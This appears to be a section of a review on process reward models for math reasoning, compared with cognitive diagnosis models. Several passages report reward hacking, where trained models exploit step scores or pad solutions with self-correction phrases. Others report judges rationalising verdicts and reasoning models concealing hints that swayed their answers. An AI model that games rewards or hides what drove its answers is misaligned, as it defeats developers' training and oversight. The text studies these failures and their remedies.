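Using the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning is riskier. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that the language model being trained can exploit systematic errors in the reward model without reasoning any better, which researchers call *reward hacking*. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, for instance, the model can increase it by adding trivial correct steps. Basing the reward on the lowest step score removes that incentive, but the model can still exploit other errors.

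Step scores are still attractive for problems that a model never solves. Some common training methods compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce those that scored above average. If every attempt reaches a wrong answer, the final-answer rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from them. Step scores could distinguish an attempt that went wrong at the end from one that was wrong throughout.

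### Comparison with sequential DINA

The formula for the first error has the same structure as the sequential DINA model. Both multiply the probabilities that each step succeeds, given that the earlier steps did, by the probability that the next step fails. Both also treat every step as necessary to the solution. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) notes that if the chance of an error is the same at every step, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. With a 10% chance per step, the first error comes at step 1 in 10% of solutions and at step 2 in 9%, and 35% of ten-step solutions have no error.

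A reward model's score estimates the probability that a particular written step is correct, whereas the probability in sequential DINA is the chance that an examinee with a given mastery profile will complete the step, which we can calculate before the examinee writes anything. If two AI models write the same solution, a reward model gives them the same scores, even if one fails every similar problem. A diagnosis model uses its Q-matrix to estimate a lasting property of the examinee from marks on many problems, whereas reward models usually have no skill list.

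A reward model therefore acts as the marker, and a diagnosis model could in principle use its marks if they were accurate enough. Suppose examinees with a skill complete a certain step correctly 90% of the time and those without it 20% of the time. If the reward model passes every correct step and, like the most lenient labels in the constructed table, 94% of wrong ones, the recorded success rates become 99% and 95%. A failing mark would still be good evidence that the examinee lacked the skill, but examinees without the skill would fail less than 5% of the time, so the test would need many more items to diagnose them.

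### How well reward models find the first error

The standard test of step marking is *ProcessBench* (2024), a collection of 3,400 AI-written solutions in which people have marked the first error, if there is one. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two sets of competition problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. A reward model has to identify the step with the first error or recognize that there is none.

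The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on solutions with errors and the accuracy on solutions without them. It is low if either accuracy is low, so a model can't score well by accepting every solution. On Omni-MATH, for example, the reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on their own completion-rate labels located 12.1% of the errors and recognized 54.4% of the correct solutions, for an F1 of 19.8.

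The next table gives the average F1 that Zhang and colleagues reported across the four problem sets. Its last three rows compare sources of labels for reward models with 7 billion parameters.

| Marker | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| o1-mini, prompted as a judge | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, trained on filtered labels | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained on filtered labels | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a judge | 61.9 |
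| Trained on human labels (264,000 examples) | 56.5 |
| Trained on a judge's labels (860,000 examples) | 46.5 |
| Trained on completion-rate labels (860,000 examples) | 40.1 |

Human labels worked best, even though there were fewer than a third as many of them and they covered only MATH problems. The order reversed when Zhang and colleagues used the same three reward models to choose among eight answers. The model trained on completion rates chose a correct answer 65.9% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the model trained on the judge's labels and 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. Taking the most common answer was more accurate than all three, at 66.2%.

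One reason is that best-of-N checks only the final answer, so it doesn't penalize a reward model for accepting bad reasoning that reaches the correct answer. Such solutions are common on hard problems. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with correct final answers contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions. Completion rates are particularly poor at catching these errors. Across 259 such Omni-MATH solutions, a model trained on an earlier public set of completion-rate labels located the error in 1.2%, a model trained on human labels in 28.2%, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B in 64.5%.

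Zhang and colleagues also found that several public reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Although these models score every step, they were largely scoring the answer.

Newer results have not beaten the highest score in the table. In November 2026, Bao and colleagues reported an F1 of 60.0 for a reward model with 4 billion parameters trained only on final answers. Their method estimates how much each step contributed to the outcome. The model was the best step-level model in their comparison, which left out the two filtered Qwen models. The highest score in that comparison was still 87.9, from o1-mini, a 2024 model. Neither the table nor their comparison includes the strongest models of 2026, which could well do better as judges. A small reward model is still useful because it can score all the steps of a solution in one pass, and training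 may require scores for millions of solutions.

### Training without step labels

The *unsupervised* reward model that Gadetsky and colleagues described in May 2026 needs neither human labels nor the known answers that completion rates require. It relies on what an ordinary language model has already learned about plausible reasoning. To score a guess about where the first error occurs, the researchers put a plus sign after each earlier step and a minus sign after the step with the supposed error. The guess gets a high score if the language model assigns high probability to all the signs.

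Instead of judging each solution separately, Gadetsky and colleagues put several marked solutions into one text, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. They train the reward model to propose error positions that score well together. This joint score can become very high if every solution has its error marked at the same step, wherever the real errors are, so they added a correction for this and another term that stops the model from becoming certain too early.

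They used a language model with 14 billion parameters and the PRM800K solutions without their labels. The average F1 over the four parts of ProcessBench was about 48, compared with 37 when the same language model judged solutions one at a time. Zhang and colleagues got a higher F1, 56.5, with human labels and a model half the size.

The gap disappeared when the models were used to choose among eight answers. The unsupervised model was right 60.1% of the time, and an otherwise identical model trained on the human labels was right 60.0% of the time. Eight other reward models scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so this test hardly distinguishes models that mark steps well from those that mark them poorly.

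Gadetsky and colleagues used the step scores as rewards to train three language models with reinforcement learning. When the reward model was trained on human labels, one language model collapsed into reward hacking within 50 rounds of training and another after several hundred. Both finished training without signs of hacking when the reward model was unsupervised. The smaller of the two then averaged about 47% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43% when its reward came from checking final answers. The third language model eventually exploited both reward models. The researchers don't yet know why the unsupervised reward model was harder to exploit, so its advantage may not hold for larger models or longer training.

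In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (June 2026), Jia, Fang and colleagues use final answers without sampling continuations. They assume that a solution reaches the right answer only if every step is correct. For each step, the reward model estimates the probability pₜ that the solution so far contains an error. Training combines these probabilities into one estimate for the whole solution and compares it with whether the final answer was wrong.

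The obvious way to combine them is to take the largest, since one error is enough. When Jia and colleagues tried this, the reward model learned to judge only the complete solution and gave meaningless scores to the earlier steps. They replaced the maximum with a weighted average in which larger error probabilities get more weight:

combined estimate = Σ wₜpₜ, where wₜ is proportional to exp(pₜ/α)

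A small α brings the result close to the maximum, and a large one brings it close to the plain average. For example, a four-step solution might reach a wrong answer because of a mistake in the third step. If the reward model detects the error only at the last step, its estimates might be 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. If it detects the error at the third step, they might be 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The maximum is 0.9 in both cases, so using it would give the same loss. With α = 1, the weighted average is 0.44 in the first case and 0.65 in the second, so detecting the error earlier reduces the loss. Training also discourages flagging every step, because similar correct steps appear in solutions with right answers, where flagging them increases the loss.

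On ProcessBench, this method reached an average F1 of 40.2 with a 7-billion-parameter model and 37.6 with a 3-billion-parameter one. The best competing methods scored 38.1 and 30.9. This method outscored those based on completion rates without needing any continuations. With the larger model, however, another method did better on the two sets of competition problems.

Part of the trouble is probably the assumption that every solution with a right answer is free of errors. In ProcessBench, about half of such Omni-MATH solutions contained errors. In a separate experiment, Jia and colleagues marked each solution as right or wrong according to human step labels instead of the final answer. Their method then performed almost as well as a reward model trained on all the step labels. This suggests that the method can locate errors well when it has reliable information about whether a solution contains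 one.

### Allowing for repaired mistakes

Methods that stop at the first error also have trouble with solutions that correct themselves. Current reasoning models often write a wrong step, notice it and go back. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, published in September, let a solution return to a valid state. For each step, their reward model estimates a *break* probability a, that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a *repair* probability b, that it fixes an earlier one. If v is the probability that the reasoning is valid after a given step, then

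new v = old v × (1 − a) + (1 − old v) × b

Suppose the reasoning so far is valid with probability v = 0.95, and the next step looks wrong, with probability a = 0.8 of breaking valid reasoning and b = 0.1 of repairing invalid reasoning. Then v falls to about 0.20. If the following step corrects the error, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.7, v rises to 0.75. If we set every repair probability to zero, v can never rise, and the formula becomes the product of step scores, as in the sequential model.

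Each step has separate probabilities of breaking and repairing the solution, whereas a completion rate combines the two effects. A wrong step can get a high break probability even if the solution later recovers, because the recovery counts towards a different step's repair probability.

The formula also allows training on two kinds of labels. Human step labels mark whether the reasoning was valid at particular points, while final-answer labels apply to the last value of v. That value depends on every earlier break and repair probability, so a final-answer label provides some information about all of them. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K and, for each solution with step labels, three with only final-answer labels.

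Their 4-billion-parameter model scored 65.8 on ProcessBench. Removing one part at a time shows where the improvement came from. The beam search column gives average accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks.

| Version | ProcessBench | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 65.8 | 72.2% |
| No repair | 64.5 | 68.9% |
| Step labels only | 58.3 | 59.7% |
| Final-answer labels only | 56.2 | 69.5% |

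Most of the gain came from combining the two kinds of labels. Repair added 1.3 points on ProcessBench and 3.3 in beam search. ProcessBench can't fully measure the benefit of repair because its labels record only the first error. To check the repair probabilities directly, Gan and colleagues had another language model label about 10,000 pairs of steps. Steps that fixed an error generally got higher repair probabilities than steps that left it in place, although this check depends on the other model's labels being right.

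They also used the step scores in reinforcement learning, but only for problems on which every attempt had failed. The trained model averaged 65.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 63.0% for training on final answers alone and 63.3% with step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. When the scores came from an ordinary reward model trained only on step labels, the average was 59.0%, slightly below the 59.2% the language model scored before this training.

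## Adding skill and error diagnosis to the training signal

A low step score shows that a step is probably wrong, but not why. The language model that wrote it may have slipped despite having the required skills, or it may lack one of them. DINA's slip and guess rates give the probability of each explanation, and a developer would respond differently to a slip than to a missing skill.

### Careless errors and missing skills

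In a constructed example, a language model's earlier work suggests that it has a certain skill with probability 0.9. With the skill, it gets a step wrong 10% of the time (s = 0.1). Without the skill, it gets the step right 20% of the time (g = 0.2) and wrong 80% of the time. After one wrong step, Bayes' rule gives

P(skill missing) = (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 ÷ 0.17 = 0.47

After two independent errors on the same skill, it gives

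P(skill missing) = (0.1 × 0.8²) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.1²) = 0.064 ÷ 0.073 = 0.88

One error leaves the two explanations about equally likely, and a second makes a missing skill much more likely. If the model gets the second step right instead, the probability falls to 0.16. The result also depends heavily on the starting probability:

| Probability of having the skill beforehand | Missing after one error | Missing after two errors |
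|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The two errors have to be independent, but a language model may misread the same problem on every attempt. The developer therefore needs errors from different problems and a Q-matrix that shows which steps in those problems require the same skill.

The marks also have to be accurate. Suppose the reward model catches every wrong step but also flags 10% of correct ones. The probability that a step is flagged is then 0.19 if the model being assessed has the skill and 0.82 if it doesn't. The probability that the skill is missing is only 0.32 after one flag and 0.67 after two.

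After one error, a sensible developer would test whether the model has the required skill by giving it another problem that needs it. If the model has the skill, ordinary reinforcement learning should work. Suppose a problem needs the skill at three steps, and a model with the skill gets each step right 90% of the time. It would complete all three 73% of the time (0.9³), so training would have plenty of successful attempts to reinforce. If a model without the skill gets each step right 20% of the time, it would complete all three only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), and eight attempts would all fail 94% of the time. Rewarding final answers would then teach it almost nothing, and the developer would do better to supply worked solutions or easier problems that use only the missing skill.

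### Step rewards that name the error

No published reward model appears to calculate its rewards with DINA or a related diagnostic model. Researchers have used these diagnostic models to assess students and, as Liu and colleagues did with MATH, to evaluate AI systems. *Beyond Single-Value Metrics* (2025) comes closer to training. It applies neural-network versions of cognitive diagnosis to *unlearning*, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a language model, and estimates how much knowledge of each concept remains at successive checkpoints. These estimates describe the model as a whole and don't score the steps of a solution.

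Some reward models do classify errors by type. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (Pala, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes PathFinder-PRM, which processes each step twice. It first predicts whether the step contains a mathematical error, such as a wrong calculation, and whether the step contradicts the question or earlier steps. It then processes the step again with those two predictions as input and produces the reward.

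About 345,000 of its 400,000 training solutions came from PRM800K. PRM800K's human labels mark steps as wrong without giving the type of error, so the researchers had another language model add the error types. They discarded examples in which that model detected no error in a step that people had marked wrong.

Pala and colleagues trained two versions of the model to find out what the error types contributed. One predicted only whether a step had an error before giving the reward, and the other gave the reward directly. The guided search column below shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks when the reward model chose among eight candidates for each next step.

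| Version | ProcessBench F1 | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Two error types, then reward | 69.5 | 48.3% |
| Any error, then reward | 67.0 | 45.4% |
| Reward only | 67.6 | 45.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement in guided search between the first two rows comes from two small sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, on which the full version solved only two and four more problems, respectively. Taking the most common of eight complete answers scored 48.0%, almost the same as the full version. When trained on PRM800K alone, the full version led the reward-only version by just 0.3 points on ProcessBench.

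These error types are also much broader than skills. Student A's false common denominator and a failure to simplify 28/4 would both count as mathematical errors, so the labels couldn't show which skill to practise.

### Step-by-step rubrics

A *rubric*, a checklist for marking an answer, can describe errors in much more detail. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, published in November, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote a separate rubric for each of 16,000 mathematics problems. They had GPT-5 solve each problem several times, sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was right, and had GPT-5 list what distinguished the good solutions from the bad. The rubric items cover sound practice, known pitfalls and optional extras such as checking the result by another method.

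During training, a smaller language model judges which items apply to a solution and attaches each one to a step. The pitfalls on a problem's list equally share a total penalty of 1 point. In the constructed mixed-number example, if the list had two pitfalls and one was changing a denominator without changing the numerator, Student A's second step would lose half a point. The method then compares the step's total with the totals for the same-numbered step in other attempts and adds the result to the reward for the final answer.

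Xie and colleagues first checked how often a single reward for the whole solution would be wrong for individual steps. In about 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct.

They then trained this model and a larger one in several ways. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

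| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| Final answers only (DAPO, a strong recent method) | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| One rubric score for the whole solution | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Rubric scores for separate steps | 72.5% | 75.8% |

The smaller model reached 72.0% with only the pitfalls, nearly as much as with the full rubric. That is encouraging for diagnosis, since a list of pitfalls resembles BUGGY's list of bugs. But the pitfalls came from GPT-5's mistakes, and a much smaller model may make different ones. Each rubric is also specific to one problem, so the method, like ordinary step scores, doesn't connect the same mistake across problems.

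The researchers also report that the share of AIME 2025 problems solved with a right answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% (10 of 29) with whole-solution rubrics to 46.7% (14 of 30) with step rubrics. These are too few problems to establish much.

### Training the judge to give honest reasons

A diagnosis is useful only if the judge's stated reasons are right, and training a judge on its final verdicts can make its reasons worse. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that compare two answers to a request. The judge lists criteria, decides which answer is better on each, and then picks an overall winner.

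Reinforcement learning that rewarded the judge only for choosing the correct winner raised its accuracy on that choice from 72.8% to 74.9%, but the accuracy of its verdicts on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The judge could earn full reward by picking a winner from surface cues, such as length, and then writing verdicts to match.

The proposed remedy, STEP-GRM, uses a second language model that sees the two answers and a single criterion, but not the judge's other verdicts or its choice of winner. The judge earns part of its reward by agreeing with this model on each criterion. High-quality reference rubrics also guide the judge during training. Its accuracy on individual criteria rose to 65.8%, and it picked the right winner 76.7% of the time. Without the reward for criteria, its accuracy on them was only 56.5%, so the reference rubrics alone were not enough.

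Chen and colleagues tested general answers rather than mathematical steps, and another language model calculated the accuracy figures from human feedback. But the same thing could easily happen to a reward model that names missing skills. If training rewards it only for recognizing wrong steps, nothing keeps the skill names accurate.

### Choosing practice by missing skill

Developers can also use a diagnosis to choose training problems instead of setting rewards. He, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training*, call their version STAT. It has three stages:

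1. A step-level reward model scores a small language model's solutions to 1,000 MATH problems. A problem counts as difficult if the last step or the average step scores low, or if any earlier step scores very low.
2. A stronger model, GPT-4o mini, reads the solutions to the difficult problems and names the missing skills from a fixed list. The result is a *Missing-Skill-Profile*.
3. The program picks training problems that use those skills, in proportion to how often each skill was missing. In a second version, GPT-4o mini writes new problems for them.

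The most useful comparison is with a method that starts from the same difficult problems but picks training problems by embedding similarity instead of skills. The table shows accuracy on 4,000 other MATH problems and the average over nine tests, including MATH.

| Training problems | Llama 3B, MATH | Llama 3B, average | Qwen 3B, MATH | Qwen 3B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 30.5% | 55.8% | 39.4% |
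| Ordinary MATH training set | 44.8% | 31.1% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Picked by similarity | 46.0% | 32.8% | 57.5% | 41.6% |
| Picked by missing skill | 51.5% | 36.5% | 58.4% | 44.1% |
| Written for missing skill | 50.2% | 37.2% | 59.4% | 44.6% |

Selecting by skill beat selecting by similarity for both models, which is the best evidence so far that naming skills can improve training. Some of the advantage remained after further reinforcement learning. On MATH itself, however, the Qwen model ended at 62.8% with skill-based selection and 61.6% with reinforcement learning alone.

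He et al. found that even models trained extensively on MATH often lacked basic skills such as elementary algebra. The skills they lacked most often were not necessarily the most common ones in the training set, which helps explain why training on more of the same data improved them so little.

STAT has no equivalent of a slip rate, so it counts every error that GPT-4o mini attributes to a skill as a sign that the skill is missing. In a hypothetical case, a model has a skill that 200 problems need and slips on 10% of them, making 20 errors. It lacks another skill that only 15 problems need and fails 80% of those, making 12 errors. STAT would assign more practice to the first skill. A cognitive diagnosis model would also count the successes and identify the second skill as missing. Nobody seems to have tested whether choosing practice that way would improve STAT's results.

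### Estimating how often judges are wrong

PathFinder-PRM, the step rubrics and STAT each took their error or skill labels from a single language model, which makes mistakes. Taking a majority vote among several judges can reduce these mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2).

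The independence of the judges' errors matters more than the number of judges. The next table assumes that each judge is still right 80% of the time, but that some of the errors are on steps that all the judges misjudge.

| Share of each judge's errors common to all | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 98% |
| Half | 87% | 90% |
| Three quarters | 84% | 85% |
| All | 80% | 80% |

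Language models often learn from similar text, and some derive from the same parent, so shared errors are likely.

A majority vote also gives good and poor judges equal weight. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each judge's error rates without knowing the right answers. When judges are marking steps, the method alternates between estimating which steps are correct and estimating how often each judge is wrong.

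This method is expectation-maximization for DINA with a single skill, with steps in place of examinees and judges in place of items. Each judge's two error rates are the slip and guess rates. The method needs at least three judges for the same reason that DINA needs at least three items per skill.

Suppose one judge is right 95% of the time, two others are right 65% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right 85% of the time, less often than the best judge alone. If half of all steps are correct, and the best judge accepts a step that the other two reject, the odds are 5.5 to 1 that the step is correct. Dawid and Skene's method would therefore accept the step, even though most of the judges rejected it.

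The method relies on agreement between judges, so shared errors distort its results. If three judges always made the same mistakes, they would agree on every step, and the method would rate them all as perfect. Developers can detect this by having people mark a sample of the steps.

*Many-facet Rasch models*, which John Michael Linacre developed in the 1980s for exams with human markers, estimate how severe each judge is:

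log odds of a pass = examinee's ability − difficulty of the task − severity of the judge

If a lenient judge would pass a step 80% of the time, a judge who is one unit more severe would pass it 60% of the time. The model can correct for this difference when different judges have marked different AI models, as long as the judges have also marked some of the same solutions. But correcting for severity doesn't make the judges accurate, and the model can't detect a false step that every judge accepts.

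Item response theory can also treat the judges as examinees. Each judge gets an ability and each step gets a difficulty, meaning how hard it is to mark correctly. Differences in difficulty explain some shared errors. If three judges are each right on 96% of easy steps and 64% of hard ones, and half the steps are hard, their average is still 80%, but their majority is right only 85% of the time, instead of the 90% expected if all steps were equally hard. A single difficulty for each step can't explain every shared error, because two judges from the same parent model may both fail on a step that a weaker, unrelated judge gets right.

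### Evidence against step rewards

Better labels won't help if step rewards are the wrong kind of feedback for the problem. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen models (0.6 to 3 billion parameters) on two sets of artificial puzzles. In one set, the model must work out the price of a dish from a chain of price comparisons, and in the other, it must decide whether a conclusion follows from a list of rules. About half of the puzzles have no answer because a premise is missing or altered, and the model should recognize this.

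Rewarding final answers failed completely on the price puzzles. All three models learned to reply "Unknown" every time, which is correct for exactly half of the puzzles.

The researchers then tried many kinds of step reward. They divided the reasoning by sentence, line or explicit marker, and rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately or in a weighted combination. The scores came from a language model acting as judge, rules that compared intermediate values with the correct ones, or the model's uncertainty about the words it generated. None of these gave a useful learning signal for any of the models on either set of puzzles. Rewards that seemed plausible for one set didn't suit the other.

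The failure of the comparison with correct intermediate values is the most striking, because inaccurate judges can't explain it. Adding one complete correct solution to each group of attempts worked, raising the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 50% to 99.3% on the price puzzles. Starting with easier puzzles brought the same model to 97.1% but failed for the smallest model.

This pattern fits the distinction between slips and missing skills. If the models couldn't yet follow a long chain of comparisons, they would mostly learn from marked steps that they were wrong, but they could learn what to do from a worked solution. The researchers did not test this interpretation, though. They also give no figures for the step-reward experiments, and their models were small. Xie and colleagues' gains show that step rewards can work for larger models that already solve some of the problems.

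### When training changes what the score measures

A score can measure a skill well until developers start training on it. In a hypothetical example, a language model writes 1,000 solutions, of which 300 are sound. Another 20 are unsound but have a polished style that raises their scores. The reward model gives a high score to 90% of each group and to none of the remaining solutions. Of the 288 solutions with high scores, 94% are sound.

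Training reinforces whatever earned a high score. On hard problems, the polished style may be much easier to learn than sound reasoning. Suppose training leaves the number of sound solutions at 300 but gives 500 of the unsound ones the polished style. The number of high scores then rises from 288 to 720, but only 38% of them go to sound solutions.

In DINA's terms, the guess rate has risen from 3% to 64%. An analyst who kept using the old rate would conclude that the model had gained a skill when it had only learned to imitate the signs of one. More detailed labels don't prevent this, because a model can learn to produce the signs of each skill.

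*VeriGate* shows this happening. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the product of its step scores, with no reward for right answers. The step scores rose quickly while the share of right answers hardly changed. On a sample of MATH problems, the model scored 14.2%, compared with 39.8% for one trained on final answers alone. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the two methods were almost equal, at 61.0% and 61.7%, so the harm isn't always this large.

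A second reward model, not used in training, exposed the problem. On a set of hard problems, the reward model used in training gave the solutions an average score of 0.51, while the second gave them 0.03. A separate scorer is therefore a useful check, as long as it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

*VeriGate* also tests limiting the step scores' influence by using them only when every attempt at a problem has a wrong final answer, and otherwise rewarding final answers alone. Adding this rule to the 1.5-billion-parameter model's training raised its MATH score from 14.2% to 39.6%. The full method also gives each step credit for the steps that follow it and compares the results across attempts, which brought the score to 41.6%. The comparison removes any reward for a trick that raises every attempt's scores equally, but a trick that appears in only some attempts can still be rewarded.

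Xie and colleagues found a different kind of gaming. With one rubric score for the whole solution, the model learned to repeatedly announce corrections to its own work, apparently because the rubric rewarded visible checking. On AIME 2025, its solutions averaged 25.4 self-correction phrases, up from 0.9 before training. With step rubrics the average was 14.8, still far above the starting level. They had capped the total reward for each type of rubric item and kept the rubric score separate from the final-answer reward. Merging the two rewards lowered average accuracy only slightly, from 72.5% to 72.1%.

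STAT avoids much of this pressure because it never rewards the model for a favorable diagnosis. It uses the Missing-Skill-Profile only to choose problems, and the model then trains on solutions to them. An inaccurate profile would still waste training on the wrong problems.

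## Whether written steps show how the answer was reached

Step scores, rubrics and missing-skill profiles all treat a language model's written steps as evidence of how it solved a problem, but the model may have reached its answer another way. Test developers have the same difficulty with students, who can find an answer using one method and write down another. They have developed ways to check whether the written steps match the method used, and AI researchers now run comparable checks on language models.

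### How testers check people's reasoning

Researchers in educational measurement call the results of such checks *response-process evidence*. Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, trace the idea to the 1999 edition of the main American guidelines for test developers, which require this evidence whenever the meaning of a score depends on an assumption about how examinees think. NAGB, the board that oversees the main US national school tests, gives an example in *Evidence based on Response Processes*. If developers claim that a test measures higher-level thinking, they should show that students work the answers out and don't just recall them.

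The most direct way to find out how students reached their answers is to ask them, either by having them think aloud while they work or by interviewing them after the test. Other methods rely on behaviour. The developers of a Massachusetts test for adult learners used response times to check whether people were guessing without reading the questions. Yaneva, Clauser and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the validity of test scores using response process data*, tracked the eye movements of 26 students answering multiple-choice medical questions. Wrong answers tended to go with working backwards from the options to the question.

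Interviewing a student after the test doesn't disturb their work, but they may have forgotten what they did or may give a tidier explanation than the truth. Thinking aloud relies less on memory but can change how the student does the task. For example, if Student A had to explain each line of the mixed-number sum, they might notice the false denominator and correct it. An interviewer's questions can also suggest an answer.

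Testers therefore compare what examinees say with other evidence. Zhang and colleagues, who built Q-matrices from AI-written solution steps, recommend treating those steps as claims to check too. Testers often skip this check even for people. Padilla and Benítez cite a review in which only 1.8% of validity papers examined how examinees arrived at their responses.

### Correctness, dependence and disclosure

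A language model's written steps can help produce its answer. But the model also computes with *activations*, the internal numbers it calculates as it processes text, and some of that computation may never appear in the written steps. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it accurately reflects what produced the answer. Many assume that written reasoning is faithful. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using written reasoning also treated it as a way to interpret the model.

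It helps to ask three things separately about a written solution:

- *Correctness:* Is each step true, and does it follow from the earlier ones?
- *Dependence:* Would the final answer have changed if the steps had been different or missing?
- *Disclosure:* Do the steps mention what in fact drove the answer?

In a hypothetical example, three language models solve 2 1/2 + 4 2/4 and write the same four correct lines, ending in 7. Model X needed the lines to reach 7. Model Y had memorized the problem from its training data and would have answered 7 without them. Model Z copied the 7 from a note in its instructions and then wrote a calculation to match.

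A step-level reward model gives all three solutions the same high scores because their written steps are identical. Those scores are right about whether the steps are correct, but they can't distinguish X from Y or Z. To do that, a researcher has to change the conditions and see whether the answer changes. If we ask for the answer with no working, Y still gets 7 and X probably doesn't. If we change the note to 8, Z's answer changes too.

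A more thorough checker has the same limit. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches the web for evidence about factual claims and uses a logic program to test whether each step follows from its premises. The tool can flag a wrong launch date for the Hubble telescope, but it can't show whether the model used that date to reach its answer.

### Planted hints

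Researchers usually test whether a model discloses what influenced its answer by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that an answer suggested by a supposed expert could sway a model whose written reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or added mistakes to it, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly by task. Both groups studied models that preceded today's reasoning systems. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mention such hints significantly more often than other models do.

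Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the broadest of the recent tests, on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times across the five kinds of hint below. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. A second procedure searched for telltale words and sent unclear cases to three other AI judges.

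| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by words and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from a restricted answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |
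| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The gap for the professor hint probably exists because the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often didn't treat the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer. Whether such a mention counts as disclosure depends on how disclosure is defined, so a single disclosure rate means little without that definition.

The rates also depend on the model and on the wording of the hint. By Claude's judgment, individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of their switched answers, and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, whereas researchers at Anthropic had reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. Young's hints were more explicit, which may account for much of the increase. Some switches may have had nothing to do with the hint, because each model answered each question without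 a hint only once.

By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answers they wrote for the user. An analyst who sees only the answers will therefore miss most cases where the hint influenced the model.

### Changing the steps

Researchers test dependence by intervening on the steps themselves. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut solutions off after each step and had the same model finish them 50 times. They measured a step's importance as

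P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing from before it)

In one geometry solution, the model wrote two steps, worded almost alike, that questioned whether it had made a mistake. The first had no effect on the probability of its final answer. In the second, it found a wrong sign in the position of a point, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

In the solutions of a small Qwen model, only 1.8% of steps changed the probability by a clear margin of more than ten percentage points. Du and colleagues asked other language models to find these steps from the text. The best did better than chance but reached only about a ninth of the attainable score. Training models for the task greatly improved their results on solutions with wrong answers. Of the 0.5% of steps the trained models rated most important, 55% to 60% were in fact important, close to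 the limit set by noise in the measurements. On solutions with right answers, the figure was only 8% to 16%, although about 70% was attainable.

This is a problem for reward models trained on completion rates. When the model that wrote a solution also generates the completions, the rates contain information about how the answer depends on the steps. But the reward model has to predict the rates from the text, and the text of a correct solution seems to contain little information about which steps changed the outcome.

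An answer may depend on a step even if writing that step down barely changes the answer's probability. This can happen when the model would almost always have worked out the intermediate value anyway. Deleting a step can also mislead. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that a model can often recover from the loss of an important step because other steps repeat the same information. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that corrupting one step at a time mostly changed accuracy by about two percentage points or less. The exception was a set of logic puzzles with closely linked steps, where accuracy fell by 8.8 points.

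Tests that insert errors can also overstate how much a model relies on the last steps of a solution if those steps include the final answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave a small Qwen model complete solutions to GSM8K word problems, with the last third of each corrupted. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when the solutions ended with a line stating the answer, because the model mostly copied that answer, but by only 4 points when the line was removed.

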